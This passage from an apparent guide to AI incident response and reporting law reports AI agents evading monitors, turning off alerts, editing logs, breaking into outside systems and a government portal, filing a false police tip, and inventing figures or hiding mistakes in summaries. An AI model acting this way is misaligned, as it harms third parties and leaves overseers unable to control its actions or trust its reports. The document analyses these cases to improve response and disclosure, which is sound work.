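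OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, usually makes the final decision on its recommendations, and can act without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse decisions. If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask the group for an urgent review while its chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leaders. OpenAI sets no time limit for this, so the chair should have a deputy on the on-call rota.

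According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. A request to withdraw a model that customers already use would probably meet more resistance.

It is less clear who would prepare the evidence on biological risk. In the blog post *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, Goryachev (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team and moved the work to other groups. If that is right, responders need an up-to-date list of who does this work.

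OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment, so an investigator's findings could affect whether the next model's training continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It also accepts that the process will slow releases.

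### A bypass of a biological safeguard

Suppose a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its developer released it with a filter that blocks such help. An outside researcher reports a way past the filter. The on-call responder reproduces it, tightens the filter as far as possible and calls the incident commander. As the team investigates, it reports different findings to different people.

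| Finding | Who receives it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass works on the public model | Technical lead | How to close it |
| A biologist confirms that the answers would help a novice | Commander and the framework's decision-makers | Whether the original assessment still holds |
| Logs show that some accounts used the bypass | Investigators and lawyers | Whether to ban users or call the authorities |
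| The model gives more help than release tests showed | Staff who test dangerous abilities | Whether the model has passed a higher threshold |
| Other models have the same gap | The teams responsible for those models | Whether to restrict them too |

The commander can restrict the model immediately. It is harder to decide how long the company may keep the model available with a weakened filter. Suppose the release assessment assumed that people would make 20 serious attempts a month to get dangerous help, and that the filter would miss 1% of them. That is 2.4 successes a year, just under the company's limit of 3.

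The new bypass works half the time. If every attacker learns of it, it will add about 0.33 expected successes a day and use up the remaining margin of 0.6 in 44 hours. If the emergency filter halves the bypass's success rate, the margin will last about 90 hours.

If engineers cannot close the gap within that time, keeping the model available exceeds the risk the company accepted at release. The framework's decision-makers then decide whether to keep it available, and they should hear about the bypass on the first day so that they have time to prepare. If the model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed, they should hear immediately, because the calculation no longer applies.

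Executives may argue that withdrawal would achieve little because a rival's model gives the same help. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework lets responders decide whether that argument holds. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any Risk Report in which the argument plays a major role. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

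The company may still have a decision to make after engineers close the bypass. If the repaired filter misses 2% of attempts instead of 1%, the company can expect 4.8 successful attempts a year, which is over its limit. It then needs to strengthen the filter, restrict access or explain why it now accepts more risk.

The estimate of 20 attempts a month is the weak point. If the true figure were 200, the original filter would already have let through 24 attempts a year. Responders' logs can help correct the estimate, but they omit attempts that nobody detected. A company also needs a risk limit before it can calculate a deadline, and Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a limit, executives have to decide how much risk is acceptable in the middle of an incident, when they are under the most pressure to keep the model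 running.

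## Reporting to authorities and to those affected

The law requires developers to report some incidents to a government, occasionally within a day. Organisations that a model has harmed may need to know even sooner, because they can often limit the damage themselves. The reporting laws are new and cover few of the incidents described so far, so developers usually have to decide for themselves whom to tell.

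### The EU's rules for models and for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for companies that develop models and companies that supply certain systems built with them. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

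The second duty, which does not yet apply, falls on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. They will have to report an incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where it happened. The deadline will be 15 days, shortened to 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A model developer that also sells a high-risk system will have to meet both duties.

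The Act sets no number of days for model developers to report. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Code allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

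The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. Signatories must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and public databases, give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them, and keep the documents for at least five years. A developer that has not signed still has a legal duty to report, but must judge how much delay is "undue".

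### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger (Brookings). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the 15 days run from discovery, and urgent reports go to the appropriate authorities, which could mean the police.

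Deception of the developer is one of four kinds of critical safety incident. The others are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law uses "catastrophic" only for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

A report needs few details, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. O'Melveny, another law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general enforces the penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers.

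New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The two states now define catastrophic risk the same way (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report, while California allows 15 days. New York's deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

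With such a short deadline, the starting point matters. The Act's original text counted from when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had happened, as Mondaq explained before the amendments. A developer should plan on whichever comes first, since a regulator is unlikely to object to an early report.

Under New York's RAISE Act, reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also make detailed rules. The only penalty figures come from a weak source, AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state attorney general can also enforce some of the obligations.

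| | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Model developer | System provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| In force | Yes | Not yet | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| What counts | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
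| Clock starts | Developer knows its model was involved | Provider becomes aware of the incident | Discovery | Knowledge or reasonable belief, in the original text |
| First report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Follow-up | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Fuller report if the first was incomplete | Developer may amend its report | Department may make rules |
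| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million (weak source) |

Both states can accept reports under a federal rule instead of their own. California requires the federal standard to be substantially equivalent to its own or stricter (Counsel Stack, a legal database). Congress has not yet created such a standard. Senators Hawley and Murphy have introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act (AI Central). The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

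Illinois has followed California's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI there to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities. These rules mostly concern the content models produce, so they might not cover an agent that broke into a foreign company.

### Why the best-known incidents of 2026 did not count

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Mission Local). Nobody had died or been injured, and the category for deception probably did not apply either, because the agents had escaped during a test.

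SB 53 probably would not have required developers to report the other incidents either. The intrusion into a government website and the false tip that landed in a spam folder injured nobody. People did die in Tumbler Ridge, but the company had not lost control of its model, and the number of deaths was far below the level the law treats as catastrophic.

The governor had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks choosing the narrower one was a mistake. In August, OpenAI called on California to widen SB 53 to cover serious incidents in training and evaluation, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

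*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI's risks before writing stricter rules. On this view, a reporting duty is useful mainly for what officials learn from it. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The 2026 cases support that conclusion, because officials learned about a new kind of failure largely from what the companies and their victims chose to publish.

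If the threshold were lowered so that developers had to report every time a model crossed a boundary in a test, the state could receive tens of thousands of reports, most of them trivial. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would be more practical. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare intrusion described below and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, without requiring a report of every sandbox escape that harmed no one outside the company.

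The public cannot tell how many reports developers have filed under SB 53. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, according to the legislative summary published by Sidley. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to report to the legislature and the governor. Those reports begin in 2027 and will contain aggregated, anonymous information, so outsiders may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

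### One incident, four deadlines

Suppose a developer sells an agent that manages electricity use in hospitals. The developer has signed the EU's Code and has customers in France, California and New York. On Monday 1 March 2027, a hospital in New York calls to say the agent has cut power to two wards. All times in the table are New York time.

| Time | What the team knows | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
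| Monday 8:00 | The agent may have cut the power, or someone may have set it up wrongly | The team records the time of the call |
| Monday 8:40 | Logs show that the agent sent the commands against its instructions, and the team disconnects it everywhere | The EU clock starts |
| Monday 10:00 | A hospital in Lyon has the same problem, and a patient there is hurt. At 11 other hospitals, local equipment is still following schedules the agent wrote | The Californian and New York clocks start, with 24 hours to report because more people are in danger |
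| Monday 10:05 | The same | Staff telephone the 11 hospitals |
| Monday 13:00 | Ten of the 11 have switched to manual control | The lawyer sends the urgent reports, 21 hours early |
| Tuesday 10:00 | All the hospitals are safe, but the cause is unknown | The 24-hour deadlines pass |
| Wednesday 8:40 | An update is the main suspect | The shortest EU deadline, 2 days, passes |
| Thursday 10:00 | Engineers clear the update and suspect faulty price data | New York's ordinary 72-hour deadline passes |
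| Tuesday 16 March, 10:00 | Engineers have confirmed the cause | California's 15-day deadline passes |

The urgent reports are due first, and the team has to write them without knowing the cause. On Monday afternoon, the developer could report that its agent cut power at two hospitals from about 8:00, that one patient was hurt, and that the developer disconnected the agent at 8:40. It could add that one hospital is still at risk, that it does not know why the agent did this, and that it will send an update at 18:00. An official could act on this report, for example by sending someone to the eleventh hospital.

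The report should leave out the engineers' suspicion that an update caused the failure. They abandon that theory on Thursday, and by then a regulator might have told other hospitals to reverse an unrelated update.

Several legal questions are still open on Monday. Staff may have lost control of the agent, or the agent may have worked as designed but acted on faulty data. A power cut of a few hours may not be serious enough to trigger the EU's 2-day deadline. If it isn't, the developer would probably face a 15-day deadline because of the patient's injury. The team can file before settling these questions by describing the event as a possible critical safety incident, meeting the shortest deadline that might apply, and correcting the classification later.

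If everyone were already safe when the team learned of the injury, no 24-hour report would be due. The EU's 2-day deadline would come first, or New York's 72-hour deadline if the power cut was too minor for the 2-day category. California's deadline would then be last by nearly two weeks. A developer that operates in all three places may find it simplest to write one factual account for the strictest deadline and adapt it for the others.

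The 10:05 calls did the most to protect patients, but none of the three laws required them. Those laws cover reports to governments. Whether a developer must warn other organisations depends on data protection law, its contracts or its own policy.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Third-party notification can fail on the sender's side or the recipient's, and in an Australian case it failed on both. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent entered the statistics website of Services Australia, which runs the national health insurer Medicare, and retrieved data that was not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

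Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent gained access between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September.

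OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency. It says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Its five-paragraph email described the weakness, named an affected page and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. OpenAI could have sent most of that in August, although some of the reassurance about patients' records may have needed the extra time.

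OpenAI sent the email to an address for the public to report security problems. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September (Bot Mutiny).

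OpenAI had a better way to report the intrusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, but Marles says Altman did not mention the intrusion. Even without that meeting, a phone call to the Signals Directorate would probably have saved several days. An agency that receives hundreds of tip-offs has little reason to treat one as urgent if it isn't signed by a known contact, so the sender needs to make sure someone has read it.

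Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no reporting duty and set no start date. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to settle how companies must give notice.

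### Anthropic and the Philadelphia police

The false tip from Anthropic's model caused less trouble, but police again complained about delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip at 11:27 pm on 18 July, during the test on randomly chosen web pages described earlier. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms (The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

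According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, stopped the test and added a further check to future tests. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. It also told the White House. The police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems, but called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

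| Interval | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event to discovery by the developer | Up to 55 days | 72 days |
| Discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Event to notice | 84 days | 81 days |
| Notice to first response | Almost 36 hours for staff to open the email | Meeting the next day |

The totals are almost the same, but most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the tip. Faster notification would have saved the police nine days at most. To save the other 72, Anthropic would have had to check what its model was submitting while the test was running.

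Nine days was still too long to wait before calling the police. The false tip described someone near the scene of a real murder, and until Anthropic called, it could not rule out that a detective was looking for that person. Anthropic did not need to investigate before telling the police which tip was false. A short message on 29 September would have been enough, and the explanation could have followed.

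### Early notice and legal caution

Lawyers have sound reasons to delay a notice. Early accounts are often wrong, and an opponent can quote them in court. Anything OpenAI or Anthropic writes to a victim may end up in proceedings already under way. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in a case OpenAI calls "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH). According to AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

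But delaying notification also carries legal and political risks. Albanese described the Medicare intrusion itself as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for it. He criticised the delay in notification much more harshly, and his government is now preparing a regulator with the power to fine companies. The delay may well have harmed OpenAI more than an incomplete email in August would have.

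A quick disclosure can warn affected organisations early but may be incomplete. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which gave three organisations an early warning. It later explained that it had used AI agents to search its records because it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the search missed some relevant records. In August it found a fourth case, from January. It corrected the public account and says it has notified everyone affected.

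Developers can avoid much of the conflict by limiting the first notice to what they have observed. It can state that a model entered a particular system at a particular time, without calling the event a breach, assigning fault or guessing at a motive. Lawyers can approve a template with those limits in advance, so that they only need to check the details during an incident. One hour should be enough for a private notice and four hours for a report to a regulator, unless the legal deadline is sooner.

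Governments can make early reporting less risky for companies. In Australia, companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties (HeadTopics). California exempts reports from public records requests, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Protection should cover the act of reporting but not the failure itself, or a company could escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting promptly.

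### Notice of a weakness that nobody has repaired

Responders may hesitate to describe an unrepaired weakness, because each extra reader could leak or exploit it. That risk is a reason to limit who receives the details, but not to withhold them from the organisation that has the weakness. The organisation cannot repair a weakness it does not know about, and other attackers may find it on their own.

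If there were a 1% chance each day that another attacker would find the weakness, the chance would reach about 25% over the 29 days that OpenAI waited and about 57% over the full 84 days. The 1% is only illustrative, and the true figure may be higher now that attackers use AI. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, 36 hours is too long for an email to sit in an inbox.

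The details each recipient needs are different.

| Recipient | What to send | When |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation the model entered | Full technical details, through a secure channel, with a telephone call to confirm | Within 24 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Maker of the faulty software | Enough to reproduce the fault | The same day |
| Regulator | What happened and who is at risk, without the method | By the legal deadline |
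| National cybersecurity agency | The method, if other organisations run the same software | The same day |

Under this timetable, Services Australia would have heard by about 13 August. OpenAI came closer to meeting it in July, when JFrog heard about the fault in its software within about a day.

Developers must meet regulators' reporting deadlines even if a patch is not ready, but an early report need not explain how to exploit the weakness. SB 53 requires only the nature of the incident, and officials who want the method can request it separately. Leaving the method out also limits the harm if the report spreads further than the developer expected.

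The affected organisation may want time to prepare before the incident becomes public. Documents reported by Information Age show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare intrusion before the government was ready. The developer can agree a date with the organisation, but should limit the delay so that other victims are not left uninformed because the organisation is embarrassed.

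### Who should own the deadlines

The on-call lawyer is the best person to take responsibility for the legal deadlines, because the commander is busy with the failure and the communications lead may not know which law applies. The lawyer records when each deadline period starts, keeps a list of what is due, and recalculates whenever the facts change, for example when an injury comes to light. The commander has to supply the facts on request, even if they are incomplete.

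The lawyer should be able to file a report without anyone's approval. If an executive could hold it back until the facts were complete, the company would tend to repeat OpenAI's August delay. The lawyer and the duty executive should both have to agree before the company decides not to report, and their reasons should be written down. Those reasons will be useful if the incident turns out to be worse than it first appeared, or if a regulator asks why it wasn't told.

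The incident commander is responsible for notices to affected organisations, because their main purpose is to limit harm. The lawyer can edit the wording within the agreed hour but cannot stop the notice. A team member then phones the organisation until someone there confirms having read it, and contacts the national cybersecurity agency if nobody answers within a few hours.

To report a failure to the authorities, a response team needs the right telephone numbers. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute, for the institute's 2025 review, that it has a 24-hour communication procedure and named contacts at the relevant government agencies. The review found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has since described its incident response plan, and the others may have internal procedures. A developer can easily test its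 contact list by calling each number during drills, including a drill at 3 am.

Reporting deadlines also continue after the response ends. If engineers resolve the hospital incident on 20 April, the developer must send the AI Office an update by 31 March and a final report by 19 June, 110 days after the first call. By then the responders will have moved on to other incidents, and the lawyer who started tracking the deadlines may have left the company. When the commander closes the incident, a named person in the legal department should take over the remaining deadlines, with a deputy who receives the same reminders.

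## Telling the public and other developers

Reports to regulators mostly stay confidential, and a private notice reaches only the organisation it concerns. Everyone else, including developers whose models may have the same fault, depends on what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI had no set procedure for deciding what to publish until September 2026, when outside researchers exposed an episode it had not disclosed.

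### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, but by 2026 few people did. In May, automated accounts began filling it with pages. By mid-June, AI agents were using it to share test answers and tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the total at roughly 17,000 posts. The site's administrator treated the pages as spam and deleted about 100 a day while the agents added about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The agents stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

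Four researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, published an account of the episode on 4 September. They had found the pages in late August while searching the internet for signs that agents were using public sites to communicate. About half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers infer that OpenAI employees discovered the agents and shut them down. If that happened by 22 June, OpenAI knew about the agents at least 74 days before the public did.

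*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* (Outlook Business). On 5 September the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, but did not say when it had learned of it.

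OpenAI defended its silence by arguing that the episode was a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, answered that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should extend existing laws to cover these events. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the attack on Hugging Face, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

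The lack of a standard is a poor reason for saying nothing, since OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack without one. It could explain uncertainty about what to include or how long to wait. The similarity to earlier cases was arguably a reason to publish, because outsiders would have learned from a second message board, this time on a stranger's website, that the behaviour recurs. Nolan reports that the European Commission has confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. If OpenAI sent it before September, the company had already judged the episode worth a regulator's attention.

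### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, twelve days after the researchers' account. Before then, the company often waited until it had several cases to report together, or added them to the documentation for a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI describing these disclosures as "ad hoc".

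OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour allows any employee to flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish the case. They place it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News describes in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

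| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Staff need to do little more investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Staff need to do more technical work first | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, such as those that call for third-party notification or a broader safety review | No fixed date |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it is still investigating, but it can delay the details because of security concerns or legal duties, or to give an outside organisation time to make repairs. Fried and Sabin report that if reviewers decide against publishing, an employee who disagrees can take the case to senior leaders.

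Each published report should describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and how far it investigated. It should also give OpenAI's interpretation, the open questions, and what the company has done or plans to do. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* adds that OpenAI will publish a report even if it has not fully corrected the behaviour.

### The first six reports

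OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In two cases, models wrote improper instructions into the summaries they use to continue long tasks, sometimes to hide their mistakes. In a third, a model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it had failed to find. In a fourth, models uploaded files to public websites so that they could cite them. In a fifth, agents working together shared files the same way, despite instructions to use only local files. In the sixth, models exchanged messages through OpenAI's internal software repository.

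Going by the discovery dates in Financial Express, OpenAI took between 38 and 153 days to publish these cases. The delay from the event could be much longer. One model uploaded a file in October 2025 so that it could cite it, but OpenAI didn't discover this until 25 May 2026, and the public heard about it 11 months after the upload. The new targets would shorten only the four months after discovery, because nobody can flag a case before noticing it.

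OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. One report gives a count of 27 affected summaries, but readers would need to know how many summaries staff checked to calculate a rate. Later totals will be just as hard to interpret. If employees flagged 200 cases in each of two quarters and OpenAI published 10 and then 20, misalignment would appear to have doubled when only the company's willingness to publish had changed. OpenAI could largely prevent this by also publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many were on each track and how many it decided not to disclose.

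The software repository case suggests what faster reporting might achieve. OpenAI discovered the messages on 25 May, probably the same discovery that failed to reach the people running its cybersecurity tests. Under a target of 12 business days, OpenAI would have had to publish a report by about 10 June, 17 days before on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue. Someone would have had to explain in plain words what the message board was and why it mattered, and the responders could have read that explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* relays an update in which OpenAI said the agents created the board without exploiting any vulnerability, so ordinary security reporting might have missed it.

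### Who chooses the cases and the dates

The framework's most useful feature is that it allows OpenAI to publish a case before understanding it. The company did so on 20 October, when it reported that agents on two internal coding tasks had turned off or weakened alerts from a system that monitors them. It did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*), but other developers with similar agents could start checking their own monitors that day.

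But OpenAI still selects the cases, and outsiders can judge its selection only when they discover something it left out. On the day the framework appeared, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May, nearly two months before the July attack. None of the six reports covers the May targeting, and it is unclear whether OpenAI knew about it at the time.

The route for employees who disagree is also flawed because it leads to senior leaders. In the wiki episode, the employees complained that executives wanted them to keep quiet. If their account is accurate, an employee in the same position would be appealing to the people who opposed publication. OpenAI could let employees appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can overrule management.

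The open-ended track is the largest gap. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track. The wiki episode probably would have too, since it affected somebody else's site. The framework therefore sets no publication date for the cases outsiders have most reason to hear about.

Some delay is reasonable while an affected organisation repairs a weakness, but a first notice can leave out the organisation's name and the method. OpenAI could promise such a notice within 12 business days for every case on the slow track, then explain each month why the case is still open.

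The October reports allow a limited check on the targets. OpenAI detected the two cases on the days they happened, 3 and 6 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), and published them 12 and 10 weekdays later. Counting from detection, it met the target for a minor investigation in both cases but missed the six-day target for cases ready for disclosure, and it is not clear which target applied. The cases were fairly easy to publish because OpenAI listed no affected outsiders. A case that embarrassed the company or exposed it to a lawsuit would be a better test. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders have little means of enforcing its targets.

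A response team can meet the targets more easily if it drafts the public report during the incident. The commander could flag the case on the first day, the record-keeper's log would supply the timeline, and the model-behaviour specialist could list what remains unexplained. Someone not responsible for the product should then review the draft.

The team will still need a separate rule for failures that do not involve misalignment. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI decided against calling the police, so a framework about models' behaviour would not have required a report on that decision.

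### What other developers publish

OpenAI wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. For now, comparing developers is difficult. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. Google's absence from that list means little, because the list comes from one sentence in a news story rather than a survey.

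Anthropic has published accounts of particular incidents, including break-ins by its models, and its Risk Reports cover lapses in its safeguards. The Risk Reports serve a different purpose from OpenAI's case reports, so comparing the two companies by counting the incidents in each would be unfair.

Publishing a failure can help competitors find their own. The attack on Hugging Face prompted a search in which Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models. Anthropic disclosed them nine days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack. If OpenAI had described its agents' message boards in June, Anthropic might have searched weeks earlier, and the three organisations might have learned of the break-ins sooner. This is speculative, because message boards are less alarming than a break-in and Anthropic might not have reacted to them.

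### Sharing in private

Some information is too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past safeguards that several companies use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 for members to share information of this kind with one another. The agreement covers three categories:

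- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses that someone could exploit to defeat a model's safeguards or interfere with how it works.
- Threats: for example, attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

The Amazon researchers' method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would clearly count as a vulnerability. Misalignment is harder to classify. Agents that organise themselves through a message board could count as a capability of concern, but a company that didn't want to disclose this behaviour could argue that exchanging messages does no large-scale harm. Adding misalignment as a fourth category would remove this ambiguity.

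Little is public about how members have used the agreement. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but it is unclear whether Amazon used the agreement to warn Anthropic about the Fable 5 bypass. The Forum could publish the number of warnings its members send each quarter and the typical time between discovery and warning, without revealing the contents of any warning.

A response team has to decide what to put in the public report and what to send only to other developers. The table gives a suggested division.

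| Information | Public report | Private warning to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | A plain description | Enough detail to search their own logs for it |
| How it got past a control | The type of control, until engineers have repaired it | The method, if they rely on the same control |
| Who it affected | A name only if the organisation agrees | A name only if they need it to prevent further harm |
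| How often it happened | The number of cases found and the number of runs checked | The same figures, with the test conditions |

The team should send the private warning first, ideally on the day it confirms the behaviour. Another developer may be running a similar test at that moment, and can pause it after reading a few lines that are too rough to publish.

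## Holding the team and the company to account

By the time a company publishes its account of a failure, its engineers have usually contained the problem and want to return to other work. The company still has to establish why the failure happened and why the response took as long as it did. Its own staff can do much of this, but they have reasons to judge themselves kindly, so outsiders need some way to check their findings.

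### Preserving the evidence first

Responders should save the evidence before anyone tries to explain the failure. In the first six hours they can copy the logs, note which versions of the model and its settings were running, save the full sequence of inputs and outputs, and restrict who can change the copies. If they wait until the company has settled on an explanation, they will tend to keep the records that support it, and routine deletion may remove the rest.

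The copies also need to be stored where the model can't access them, since METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had edited some of their logs. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

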